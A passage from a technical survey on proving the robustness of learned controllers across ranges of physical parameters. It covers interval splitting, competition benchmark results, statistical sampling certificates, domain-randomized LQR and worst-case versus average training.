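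The gain of 1.1 works at every b in [0.2, 1.95], so the term-by-term calculation fails because of the enclosure, not the controller.

### Splitting into cells

A tool can also cut the initial set into small cells and run the computation on each. Quantities vary little across a small cell, so losing a relation between them loosens the bounds less. The proof is complete when it succeeds on every cell, because together the cells cover the initial set.

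It matters which quantity the tool splits. In the term-by-term calculation, splitting the interval for b achieves nothing, however fine the cells. Even for a single known b, the bound on the next state is 1.2 + 1.1b, which is at least 1.42. The lost relation is the one between command and state, so the cells have to divide x. Consider a cell from c to c + w, with c at least zero. The term-by-term calculation encloses the next state between

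−0.945c − 2.145w and 0.98c + 1.2w,

with b still ranging over its entire interval. If 44 equal cells cover [−1, 1], each is about 0.045 wide, and both bounds stay inside [−1, 1] for every cell. With 43 cells the proof fails. The 44 small computations prove that the state never leaves [−1, 1], but not that it returns to zero, since the cell from 0 to w maps to an interval wider than itself. Splitting has rescued a safety proof and left the stronger stability result out of reach.

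Splitting each of d quantities into n cells gives n to the power d cells in total, so three parameters with ten cells each need 1,000 runs. For the 17 parameters that Tiboni and colleagues randomized for their box-pushing robot, halving every interval would give 131,072 cells, and splitting each into ten would give 10¹⁷. Splitting the initial state as well multiplies the total by the number of initial-state cells.

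The cells are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel. It can also limit their number by splitting only where the proof has failed. Jafarpour and colleagues use two layers of cells. They bound the network once on each large cell and run only the plant simulation, which takes less computation, on the smaller cells inside it. If some parameter cells still fail, the proofs for the others remain valid, and the certified set is the union of the successful cells, with gaps where the proof failed.

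For some linear problems, checking the corners of the parameter box is enough to certify the whole box. In Zhang and Xu's stability condition, the uncertain matrix entries appear only linearly, so a single solution that satisfies the condition at every corner also satisfies it everywhere inside. But the number of corners doubles with each uncertain entry. On a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, the corner check took 0.1 seconds for one cart, 2 seconds for two and 673 seconds for three, and it did not finish within three hours for four. A relaxed condition that avoids listing the corners took 0.3 seconds for four carts. For three carts, it certified a region of starting states less than 1% smaller than the one certified by the corner check.

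### What the competition tools have verified

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, runs reachability tools on a common set of neural network controllers. In the latest round, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA stores sets as polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, developed from the interval methods of Jafarpour and colleagues.

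In the table, "violated" means the tool found a run that breaks the specification, and a dash means the organisers list no result. Some benchmarks have several controllers or specifications.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Interval in the plant equations | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | None | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
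| Cart with rotating weight, stay in region | 4 | 20 s | None | Proved | Proved | – | Proved |
| Same cart, reach target (two controllers) | 4 | 5 s | None | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Acceleration error of ±0.0001 | Proved | Proved | – | Proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the current advisory | 10 s | None | 3 cases proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |
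| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | None | Proved | Proved | Violated | Proved |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | None | Unknown | Proved | – | Proved |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 0.4 s | None | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | None | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | None | Proved | Proved | Unclear | Proved |
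| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | None | Proved | Proved | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | None | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | None | Proved | Proved | – | Unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s | None | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | None | Proved for a smaller initial set | Unknown | – | – |

The tools cover a range of initial states, such as pendulum angles from 1.0 to 1.175 radians, but every benchmark fixes its masses, lengths, friction coefficients and other physical constants at single values. The quadrotor weighs 1.4 kg, for example, and the pole on the cart is 0.41 m long. Some of these values are unrealistic. The single pendulum swings without friction under a gravity of 1, and the airplane has unit mass and unit moments of inertia.

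The unicycle comes closest to an exception. Its acceleration includes an error w of at most 0.0001 in either direction, but w is an added disturbance, not a property of the machine. JuliaReach uses the extra-state construction described above, treating w as a constant with an uncertain initial value. The run therefore covers every constant error in the interval, but not an error that varies over time.

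The previous year's round was the same in this respect. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 12 benchmarks for five tools, the fifth being NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found that the four returning tools had essentially the same outcomes a year later. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

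Several rows confirm on full-scale problems that a failed proof need not mean a bad controller. JuliaReach could not determine whether the quadrotor controller was correct, but CORA proved it correct in 33 seconds. On the first double-pendulum controller, JuliaReach succeeded and CORA returned "unknown". JuliaReach did succeed on the quadrotor when initial positions and velocities were within 0.004 of zero, instead of the 0.4 required by the benchmark. CORA likewise had to shrink the initial set of the cart and pole to 40% of its size in each dimension. That controller issues 50 commands a second, so a proof covering 10 seconds spans 500 control periods, and each one can add to the excess.

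A reported violation is stronger evidence, but it applies only to the model the tool analysed. immrax models the network as adjusting its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command for a full control period. One run of the single pendulum misses the safe set under continuous control, but the other three tools proved the specification with commands held for 0.05 seconds. For attitude control, the organisers' table lists immrax's result as a violation, while their text describes it as verified.

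CROWN-Reach relied heavily on splitting intervals into smaller cells. On the navigation task, it used 640 cells for the standard controller and 25 for one trained to be easier to verify. For the quadrotor, it used 1,024 cells and took 58 minutes. Treating an unknown mass and three unknown moments of inertia as state variables would raise the quadrotor's total from 12 to 16. Halving only those four new intervals would raise the count to 16,384 cells, which would take about 15 hours at the same time per cell. CORA's 33-second proof suggests that a tighter enclosure can sometimes replace much of the splitting, but nobody entered a version with uncertain mass.

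The benchmarks also differ from the controllers discussed in the previous section. Most of the networks imitate an existing controller, and Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for only two of the plants, the navigation robot and the docking spacecraft. The docking benchmark remained unsolved. The organisers attribute this to its nonlinear specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. No network has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons.

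### Proofs over intervals of physical parameters

Some proofs outside the competition cover real parameter intervals, but those below establish stability without computing reachable sets. The usual method is to find a function of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and to show that it decreases at every step for every parameter value in the interval. The state then cannot leave a region where the function is below a fixed level. The table gives the certified widths. *Delay Independent Safe Control* is short for *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025).

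| Work | Plant | Uncertain quantity | Central value | Certified interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | Linearised pendulum | Length | 0.5 m | 0.49 to 0.51 m | ±2% |
| Zhang and Xu | One to four carts with springs and dampers, linear | Spring stiffness | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | ±5% |
| | | Damping coefficient | 0.1 | 0.095 to 0.105 | ±5% |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Nonlinear pendulum with limited torque | Factor on the torque | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | ±25% |
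| *Delay Independent Safe Control* | Linear plant with three states | Every entry of two matrices | Between −9.75 and 3.25 | 0.25 either side | ±3% to ±20% |

The pendulum length has the narrowest of these intervals, at ±2%, but the proof covers more plants than the pendulums in that range. A shorter pendulum both falls faster and responds more strongly to torque. Because Zhang and Xu give each matrix entry its own interval, the set also includes a pendulum that falls as fast as the shortest one and responds to torque as weakly as the longest. The proof has to cover this plant even though no single length produces it. This is the same loss of dependence as in the scalar example, and it probably makes the certified region smaller than it needs to be.

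*Delay Independent Safe Control* covers 18 uncertain entries with two matrix checks, whereas checking every corner of the box of intervals would take 262,144. Two checks are enough because raising one state variable in the closed loop never slows the growth of another, so the least stable case has every entry at its upper limit. The plant is a numerical example, however, and its entries do not correspond to physical parameters such as mass or friction. In another example, the paper adds delays, drawing five plants from the box and five delays between 0.2 and 3.0 seconds.

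Junnarkar and colleagues certify the widest interval for a nonlinear plant, a torque factor of 0.75 to 1.25, but they keep the pendulum's mass (0.15 kg), length (0.5 m) and friction fixed. Without friction, mass would enter the pendulum's equation only as a divisor of the torque, and this interval would be equivalent to a mass of 0.12 to 0.20 kg. Mass also divides the friction term, however, so the match is only approximate and the certificate cannot simply be restated as a mass interval.

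Some other proofs for pendulums do not cover a range of parameters. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) certifies that neighbouring motions of a pendulum converge. It splits the plane of angle and angular speed into 256 cells during training, but its equations use one fixed mass and length.

Junnarkar and colleagues also measured how much a looser enclosure shrinks the certified set of starting states, using the same controller, torque interval and decreasing function for two methods. The first method replaces the pendulum's sine term and torque limit with wedges between straight lines, which reduces the proof to matrix inequalities. It took about two seconds and certified an area of 0.80 in the plane of angle and angular speed. The second method used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which bounds the actual nonlinear functions and splits the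 set into smaller cells wherever the bounds are too loose. It took 21 minutes and certified an area of 6.0, more than seven times as large.

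## Does success on random samples imply success in the worst case?

A controller can succeed on nearly every random draw from its training range and still fail at particular values inside it. Random tests bound how common the failing values can be, and with extra knowledge about the plant, a finite number of tests can prove that the controller succeeds across the whole range. In one well-studied class of problems, a finite average cost rules out unstable plants.

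In the worked example, the loop is unstable at b = 0.15, even though that value is inside the training range. This contradicts the claim in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that a controller will perform if the randomization covers the true dynamics. Better training could not have removed every such failure, because no fixed gain stabilises the whole range.

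Training that maximises the average score can select a controller that fails on some plants, even when another controller succeeds on all of them. Suppose there are 100 equally likely plants, scores run from 0 to 1, and success means at least 0.8. Controller A scores 0.9 on every plant, so it succeeds on all 100. Controller B scores 1 on 99 plants and 0 on the last. B has the higher average, 0.99, so this training selects B.

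In addition to coverage, the paper's method uses several critics, networks trained to predict the return, and compares their predictions on a small data set from the target machine. If the predictions differ too much, the algorithm widens the randomization and trains further. Close agreement suggests that the target resembles plants the critics were trained on, but it does not prove that the controller succeeds on the target.

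### What a good average proves

Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, turns an average into a limit on failures. Suppose the cost is never negative and a run fails if it costs c or more. Then

share of failing draws ≤ average cost / c,

because a share s of draws that each cost at least c adds at least sc to the average.

In the worked example with k = 1.1, the squared state after ten steps averages about 0.15 when x(0) = 1. A run fails here if it ends at least as far from zero as it began, so c = 1. The inequality shows that at most 15% of the training range fails, and the true figure is 4.5%. The same reasoning applies to returns, with the shortfall from the highest possible return in place of the squared state. If the highest possible return is 1, the average return is 0.99, and a return of 0.5 or less counts as failure, then at most 2% of draws fail.

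With M equally likely plants, a low enough average cost does rule out failure. Each failing plant adds at least c/M to the average, so if the average is below c/M, no plant fails. For the 100 plants above, the average shortfall would have to be below 0.002, but controller B's is 0.01. An interval contains infinitely many values, each with probability zero, so no positive average cost rules out failure unless something else is known about the cost.

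### What fresh tests prove

Suppose training is over and a tester draws N new parameter values independently. If the controller's failure probability were ε or more, it would pass all N tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

After that many passes without a failure, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below ε, which is called a statistical certificate. The table gives the number of draws for several choices of ε and δ.

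| Failure probability below | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 |

N grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so higher confidence requires few extra samples, but dividing the failure probability ε by ten multiplies N by ten. Xu and Tran's best controller succeeded in all 100 severely disturbed simulations, which by the same calculation rules out a failure probability above about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for that mix of disturbances.

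The formula applies only if no test fails. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound, requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws to estimate a failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, whatever that rate is, or about 7.3 million draws at the higher confidence level.

Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997) derived the smaller sample count in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* for a slightly different purpose. They draw N plants and record the highest cost. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of all plants has a higher cost. The count does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters or on how the cost varies with them, which makes the method attractive for complicated plants. But the few plants that exceed the highest sampled cost can exceed it by any amount.

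Such a test can easily miss a narrow band of failing values. Suppose a flexible arm resonates with its controller only for loads in a band covering 0.01% of the range. The probability that all 13,809 draws miss the band is about one in four.

Testers usually draw a parameter value and an initial state together, so the certificate limits the share of pairs that fail. But a parameter value belongs to the robust set only if the controller succeeds from every initial state. If the controller failed from 0.05% of the initial states at every parameter value, it would satisfy a 0.1% limit on failing pairs, but its robust set would be empty.

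The certificate also depends on the distribution used for testing. If no region is more than r times as likely under the real distribution as under the test distribution, the real failure probability is at most r times the failure probability under the test distribution. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The Uniform Distribution*, asked which distribution a tester should use when the real one is unknown. They assumed that the parameters are independent and that each has a density that is symmetric around its nominal value and never increases away from it. If the set of good values is convex and symmetric about the nominal point, the uniform distribution over the full box gives the lowest probability of success among these distributions, so it is the cautious choice for testing.

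The worked example behaves this way, although its good set is not quite symmetric. A triangular distribution with its peak at b = 1 would reduce the failing share from 4.5% to about 0.4%. The conclusion reverses if failures lie close to the nominal value, because the good set then has a hole and is no longer convex. The triangular distribution would draw values from a small hole at its peak almost twice as often as the uniform distribution would.

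Training episodes do not count towards N. The derivation assumes that the controller is fixed before the test values are drawn, whereas training adjusts the controller until it does well on the values drawn. For the same reason, a tester who finds a failure and retrains the controller cannot validly repeat the test on the old draws. A tester can use the same draws to choose among 100 finished controllers if δ is divided by 100, which raises the required N from 13,809 to 18,412.

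In one robust control method, the scenario approach, the samples used for design also count as evidence about the resulting controller. The method optimises a controller subject to constraints from randomly drawn plants. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes it as a less conservative form of worst-case design. If the problem is convex with d design variables, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, which limits how closely the design can fit the sample. This argument does not carry over to training a neural network, because the problem is not convex and there are many weights.

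### Filling the gaps between samples

A test can cover untested parameter values if the tester knows how fast the plant's behaviour changes with the parameter. Suppose the tester can measure a safety margin, which is positive when the controller succeeds, and knows that it changes by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of the parameter. A test with a positive margin m then guarantees success at every value closer than m/L. If the tested values are close enough together, the tests give a non-probabilistic proof that the controller succeeds over the whole range.

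In the worked example, the closed-loop factor is 1.2 − 1.1b. If the margin is 1 minus the factor's absolute value, then L = 1.1. At b = 1.075, the factor is 0.0175 and the margin is 0.9825. This one test covers every b within 0.893 of 1.075, from about 0.182 to 1.968, which includes the whole certified interval [0.2, 1.95]. Without L, no number of random draws could establish this. If the tester knew only that L was at most 2.2, each test would cover half the distance, and a proof with equally spaced tests would need 49.

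The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as the number of cells does in a reachability proof. Ten values for each of ten parameters make a grid of 10¹⁰ points, which a simulator running a million episodes a second could test in under three hours. With 17 parameters, it would need about 3,200 years. Ten values per parameter may also be too few. In ten dimensions, the corner of a grid cell is more than three times as far from its centre as the middle of a face is, so each test needs a correspondingly larger margin to cover the whole cell.

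Finding a useful L is also hard. Suppose an engineer can show only that one step of the closed loop magnifies differences by a factor of at most 1.5. Over 50 steps, the guaranteed bound is then 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million, even if the true loop shrinks differences. The same accumulation of slack enlarges computed reachable sets. If a tiny change in friction determines whether a foot slips or sticks, a finite L may not exist.

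Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, combine random samples with a Lipschitz constant. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw M inputs, which can be initial states, plant parameters or both.
2. Simulate each one and record the resulting state.
3. Take the convex hull of these states, the smallest convex set that contains them, and enlarge it by a distance ε on all sides.

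This can work because the inputs can be covered with D small balls of radius ε/(2L). If every ball contains a sample, every input lies within ε/L of one, so its outcome lies within ε of a recorded state and inside the enlarged hull. If each sample lands in any given ball with probability at least q, the chance that M samples leave some ball empty is at most D(1 − q)ᴹ. More samples make this chance as small as desired, but D grows exponentially with the input dimension. Lew and colleagues also explain why smoothness is necessary. Without it, for any number of samples, one can construct a problem that needs more to reach a given accuracy.

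Their theorem uses balls to cover only the boundary of the input set, which takes fewer samples than covering the whole set. This is safe only if the most extreme outcomes come from boundary inputs. A load that is most dangerous in the middle of its range requires samples there too.

In a test on a small neural network controlling a plant with two states, they calculate, taking L = 1, that 1,400 boundary samples and an enlargement of 0.02 suffice for containment with probability at least 99.99%. The sampled sets were tighter than those from ReachLP, a formal method whose overestimate grew over the nine steps. This test varied initial states, while a hardware experiment varied plant parameters, using a free-flying robot with a mass between 10 and 18 kg and a small unknown force from the tilt of its table. The robot reached the goal safely with a planner that recomputed the sampled sets ten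 times a second, but hit an obstacle with one based on a mass of 14 kg and a level table.

### The case for tolerating rare failures

A failure probability below 0.1% may be a better goal than no failures at all. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue this for image classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where the uncertain quantity is a small change to the image. Training against the worst change lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and they think a few rare changes cause most of this drop. They therefore minimise the loss level that random changes exceed with probability at most ρ. Setting ρ = 0 recovers the worst case, except that it ignores any set of changes with probability zero.

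On CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, their classifier beat every alternative by six percentage points when the test required correct answers for 99% of the changes to an image. They also prove that, for some problems, worst-case learning needs arbitrarily many more examples than ordinary learning, but the probabilistic version does not.

The worked example supports their argument. No fixed gain works over the whole training range, but the best one, about 1.16, fails on only 4.0% of it. A designer who tolerates failure on 5% of the range can choose any gain from 1.053 to 1.170.

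A small failure probability is more reassuring when the parameter is drawn anew for each run than when it stays fixed or drifts. An image classifier faces a new perturbation with each image, so failing on one is weak evidence that it will fail on the next. A machine's mass stays the same, so if that mass lies in the failing set, the machine can fail on every run. With a failure probability of 0.1%, a fleet of 10,000 machines drawn from the test distribution would include about ten such machines. Drift is a more serious problem, because a friction coefficient that rises with wear from one end of its range to the other passes through every value in between, including any failing band, however narrow.

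### When a finite average excludes instability

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control theory, and here an average does imply something about every plant. The plant is linear, and random noise w disturbs it at every step:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

The controller is a fixed matrix of gains. Its cost is the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands. In an unstable loop the effect of the noise builds up without limit, so the cost is infinite.

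If the average cost is finite, unstable plants have probability zero, because any positive share of them would make the average infinite. When the state grows exponentially for one plant, it also does so for every plant with close enough parameters. So if the distribution gives every neighbourhood in the range some probability, as a uniform one does, a finite average rules out exponential growth at every value. This argument uses the fact that unstable plants have infinite cost, which Markov's inequality alone does not assume.

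The average cost does not bound the worst-case cost. With added noise of variance 1, the scalar plant's state has a long-run variance of 1/(1 − f²), where f is the closed-loop factor. For k = 1.1 and b uniform on [0.2, 1.95], this variance averages 2.1 but reaches 25 at b = 0.2.

With two uncertain parameters, the worst-case variance can be infinite even when the average is finite. If the growth factor a varies uniformly from 0.7 to 1.2, b varies uniformly from 0.2 to 0.7, and k = 1, then the factor a − bk reaches 1 only at the corner a = 1.2, b = 0.2, where the variance of the state grows without bound. The average variance is only 1.73 because so few plants lie near that corner.

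With finite episodes, instability no longer incurs an infinite penalty, as the worked example showed. In that example, the state at b = 0.1 grows 5.6-fold in 20 steps, but the squared final state averaged over the training range is only 0.42. That average reaches 30 after 50 steps and about 84,000 after 100, so the instability is obvious only in the longer episodes.

Discounting, which gives later costs less weight, has a similar effect. A discount factor of 0.99 per step keeps the total cost finite for any scalar loop whose state grows by less than 0.5% per step. A reward with a lower limit caps the penalty for failure even without discounting.

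Replacing the true average with an average over M sampled plants also loses the guarantee, because a finite average then shows only that those M plants are stable.

### Averaging and worst-case design on the same set

Fujinami and colleagues compare domain randomization and robust control for LQR, using the same parameter set for both. In their setup, an engineer runs N experiments on an unknown plant, estimates its matrices by least squares, and draws an ellipsoid around the estimate. With enough experiments, the ellipsoid contains the true plant with a chosen probability. The engineer can then design a controller by treating the estimate as exact (certainty equivalence), designing for the worst plant in the ellipsoid (robust control), or designing for the average over plants drawn uniformly from it (domain randomization).

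Their theorems bound the excess cost on the true plant. The leading term of each bound describes the error when there are many experiments, and the burn-in is a number of experiments large enough for the bound to hold. In the table, F measures how much information an experiment gives about the parameters, H measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in them, and d is the number of parameters. P is a matrix that grows as the plant gets harder to control, and r is how far the parameters can vary while a single gain still works. The table omits constants and the burn-in factors common to all three methods.

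| Design method | Leading term | Burn-in factor | Factor in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | trace(H F⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Domain randomization | trace(H F⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ | 4 × 10²² |
| Robust control | d ‖H F⁻¹‖ / N | The larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² | 2 × 10⁸ |

With plenty of data, domain randomization outperforms robust control. The trace term in its bound sums the contributions of all d directions in parameter space, whereas the corresponding term for robust control is d times the largest one. If one of ten directions contributes 1 and the others 0.01 each, the terms are 1.09/N for domain randomization and 10/N for robust control. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor.

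With little data, the bounds favour robust control. The last column is for a scalar plant with an unknown growth factor, whose true value is 1.05, and a heavy penalty on large commands. If the estimate is 1.01, certainty equivalence chooses a feedback gain of about 0.042, which leaves the true plant growing by 0.8% per step. A robust design stabilises the plant as long as its uncertainty set contains 1.05 and lies within [0.3, 1.8]. The huge numbers in the column are only sufficient conditions, so they do not show how many experiments any method needs.

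Fujinami and colleagues prove upper bounds for all these entries except those for certainty equivalence, which they take from earlier work. They conjecture that the weaker leading term for robust control is unavoidable, and that domain randomization needs a burn-in between the other two. Their bound does not support the second conjecture, since it gives domain randomization the longest burn-in of the three. They could not improve the bound because they could not rule out a controller that performs well over most of a wide distribution but has a very high cost near the true plant. The difference between average and worst-case performance is therefore an open problem even here, where the plant is linear and the true parameters lie in the training range.

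Their experiments are consistent with both conjectures. On a linear plant with three states, over 500 random repetitions, domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a nonlinear pendulum, where they did not test robust control, domain randomization again performed better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce.

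### Stability beyond the sampled plants

A computer cannot evaluate the average over an ellipsoid exactly, so practical algorithms use sampled plants. In their experiments, Fujinami and colleagues draw a fixed batch of plants and, at each step, ignore any plant that the current gain fails to stabilise, because its gradient is infinite. This lets the calculation continue but removes the penalty for failing to stabilise a plant, so a finite average no longer shows that the gain stabilises every sampled plant. They have no proof that the algorithm converges.

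Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in a later paper, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, by starting with a discount strong enough to make every sampled plant's cost finite. They then alternate between improving the gain and weakening the discount slightly until no discount remains. They prove that the final gain stabilises all M sampled plants, provided the plants are sufficiently alike.

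The same condition bounds the worst cost. For any M plants, the highest cost is at most M times the average, by the argument above for equally likely plants. If the plants are close enough together and the average cost is no more than eight times the optimum, the highest cost is at most twice the average, however large M is. Nguyen-Le and Matni extend this factor-of-two bound from the sampled plants to every plant in the set.

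"Close enough" is extremely restrictive, however. Nguyen-Le and Matni require the set to be no wider than

1 / (50,000 × max(‖B‖, 1) × J⁶),

where J is the optimal cost for a plant in the set, and is at least 1. For the scalar plant with b near 1 and equal weights on state and command, J is about 1.95, so the interval for b could be no wider than 0.0000004. The theorem turns an average into a worst-case bound only for plants that are almost identical.

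Both groups tested far wider ranges than their theorems cover. Fujinami and colleagues varied a pendulum's mass and length by 25% either way. In their simulations, differences between the plants made the method fail only when no single gain could stabilise them all. Nguyen-Le and Matni drew the length of a pendulum on a cart from 0.2 to 0.8 m and compared using a fixed batch of eight plants with drawing eight new ones at every step. Across 1,000 trials, fresh sampling gave a lower average cost and more consistent gains but took 22% more computing time. Fresh draws prevent the controller from fitting one batch, but no finite number of them proves anything about how it performs on plants that were never drawn.

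In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) replace gradient steps with a faster method that solves for a better gain directly. They shorten each step so that all sampled loops stay stable, and prove that short enough steps also reduce the average cost. Their pendulum example has 50 sampled loops, and the stability proof covers only those. Convergence at a steady rate to the best gain depends on a further assumption about the shape of the cost.

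*Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (2026) adds a check for the plants that were not sampled. The first part derives a certified set of possible plants from data. The second part improves the average cost over a fixed batch of sampled plants, then checks whether the new gain belongs to a set of gains certified to stabilise every plant allowed by the data. If it does not, the algorithm moves the gain back into the certified set. Under stated conditions, including exact evaluation, these corrections eventually stop. A separate proof guarantees stability, so the average is used only to improve performance.

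A designer can also change the objective so that bad plants weigh more. In place of the average cost, Fujinami and colleagues try the entropic risk,

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × cost)),

which approaches the ordinary average as t goes to zero and the worst case as t grows. With t = 1, their algorithm converged in simulation, though they have no proof that it always does. Robey and colleagues warn that the gradients of a similar objective become unstable for large t when training deep networks, which is the setting that matters for most learned controllers.

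### Controllers that identify their plant

The LQR results above concern fixed gains. A controller with memory can adapt to its plant, so it is more plausible that coverage is enough for such a controller. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study this case for plants with finitely many states and commands. They assume that the real plant is one of those in the simulator, and that training finds the controller with memory that has the best average return over all of them. They then bound the gap between this controller's return on the real plant and the best return possible there.

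Their key lemma is again a statement about averages. Suppose there are M equally likely plants, and some controller has a gap of at most C on every one. Training minimises the average gap, so the trained controller's average gap is at most C. No gap is negative, so its gap on any single plant is at most MC. To get a small C, they construct a controller that learns about its plant while running.

Let H be the number of steps in a run, with a reward of at most 1 per step, so that the gap cannot exceed H. Let D be a limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. If every two plants differ clearly in at least one situation, the controller can identify its plant early, and the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of H. Without that condition, the bound is proportional to

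D × √(M³ H ln(MH)).

The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. They also prove that for some sets of plants, every controller has a gap at least proportional to √(DMH), so the dependence on H is essentially the best possible.

The bound guarantees a small loss only for very long runs. With 100 plants, D = 10 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound stays above H, and so is uninformative, until a run reaches about 2.6 billion steps. At 50 commands a second, that would take 20 months.

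For continuous ranges, the bound depends on the probability that a random draw lands close to the real plant, rather than on M. If the return changes smoothly near the real plant, the gap is at most C divided by this probability, plus a small allowance for the difference between neighbours. With ten uniformly distributed parameters, a neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each range has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound multiplies C by 10¹⁰, the number of points in the ten-parameter grid. Chen and colleagues construct a case without smoothness where the gap is proportional to H, even though the simulator contains the real plant and training was perfect.

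Concentrating the distribution near the real plant would improve the bound. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a method that fits a Gaussian distribution of parameters to data recorded from the plant. If the simulator can reproduce the plant exactly and the data distinguish its parameters from all others, the fitted distribution shrinks to the true value as the data grow. In that limit, average performance over the distribution equals performance on the real plant. With a small data set, however, the fitted distribution may be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

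The limit D on travel between states is the assumption that matters most for safety. It means the controller can recover from any mistake while it is still identifying its plant. A robot that cannot get up after a fall violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues show that without the assumption, the gap can again be proportional to H.

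## Do controllers hold everywhere in the range they were trained on?

Controllers often do not work well everywhere in their training range. When researchers test controllers trained with randomized parameters on a grid of values across a wide training range, the controllers usually get high average scores but do badly at a few values. On narrower ranges these poor results can disappear, and randomization then sometimes beats methods that train for the worst case directly.

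### Testing on a grid

The most detailed comparison is in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022), which uses 19 tasks with six simulated machines. Each task has one to three uncertain parameters, such as ground friction or the mass of a leg. The researchers trained ten controllers from scratch for every task and training method. They then tested each controller at ten equally spaced values per parameter (10, 100 or 1,000 combinations), running 30 episodes at each combination. The worst-case score is the lowest mean return at any combination.

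The paper's own method is a form of max-min training, which aims to maximise worst-case performance instead of the average. The table gives results for seven tasks, each averaged over the ten training runs. The hopper is a one-legged robot, the half-cheetah is a two-legged runner and the ant is a four-legged walker.

| Task and training range | Nominal values only: average / worst | Randomization: average / worst | Max-min: average / worst |
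|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on cart, pole mass 1 to 31 | 734 / 24 | 932 / 318 | 966 / 822 |
| Same, pole mass 1 to 31 and cart mass 1 to 11 | 405 / 3 | 918 / 57 | 613 / 356 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 2,390 / 400 | 2,570 / 528 | 2,680 / 621 |
| Hopper, friction 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,970 / 2,840 | 3,440 / 3,420 | 2,960 / 2,880 |
| Half-cheetah, friction 0.1 to 4.0 | 2,790 / −340 | 5,930 / 3,190 | 3,890 / 3,140 |
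| Half-cheetah, friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 3,730 / 30 | 8,110 / 6,760 | 6,000 / 5,270 |
| Ant, torso mass and two leg masses | 316 / −99 | 3,620 / −320 | 2,660 / 100 |

The pendulum scores are the easiest to interpret because they count the steps for which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. With both masses uncertain, the randomized controllers averaged 918 but scored only 57 at the worst combination. The average was 82 points below the maximum, and the worst score was 943 below it. By Markov's inequality, at most eight of the 100 combinations can have scored that low.

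When only the pole mass was uncertain, the randomized controllers fell short by a total of about 680 points over ten masses. The worst mass accounts for practically all of this (1,000 − 318 = 682), so the controllers failed at that mass and balanced the pole almost perfectly at the other nine. A plot of the scores against mass shows that they did badly with light poles, so the failing mass is probably the lightest, at about a fifth of the nominal mass of 4.9.

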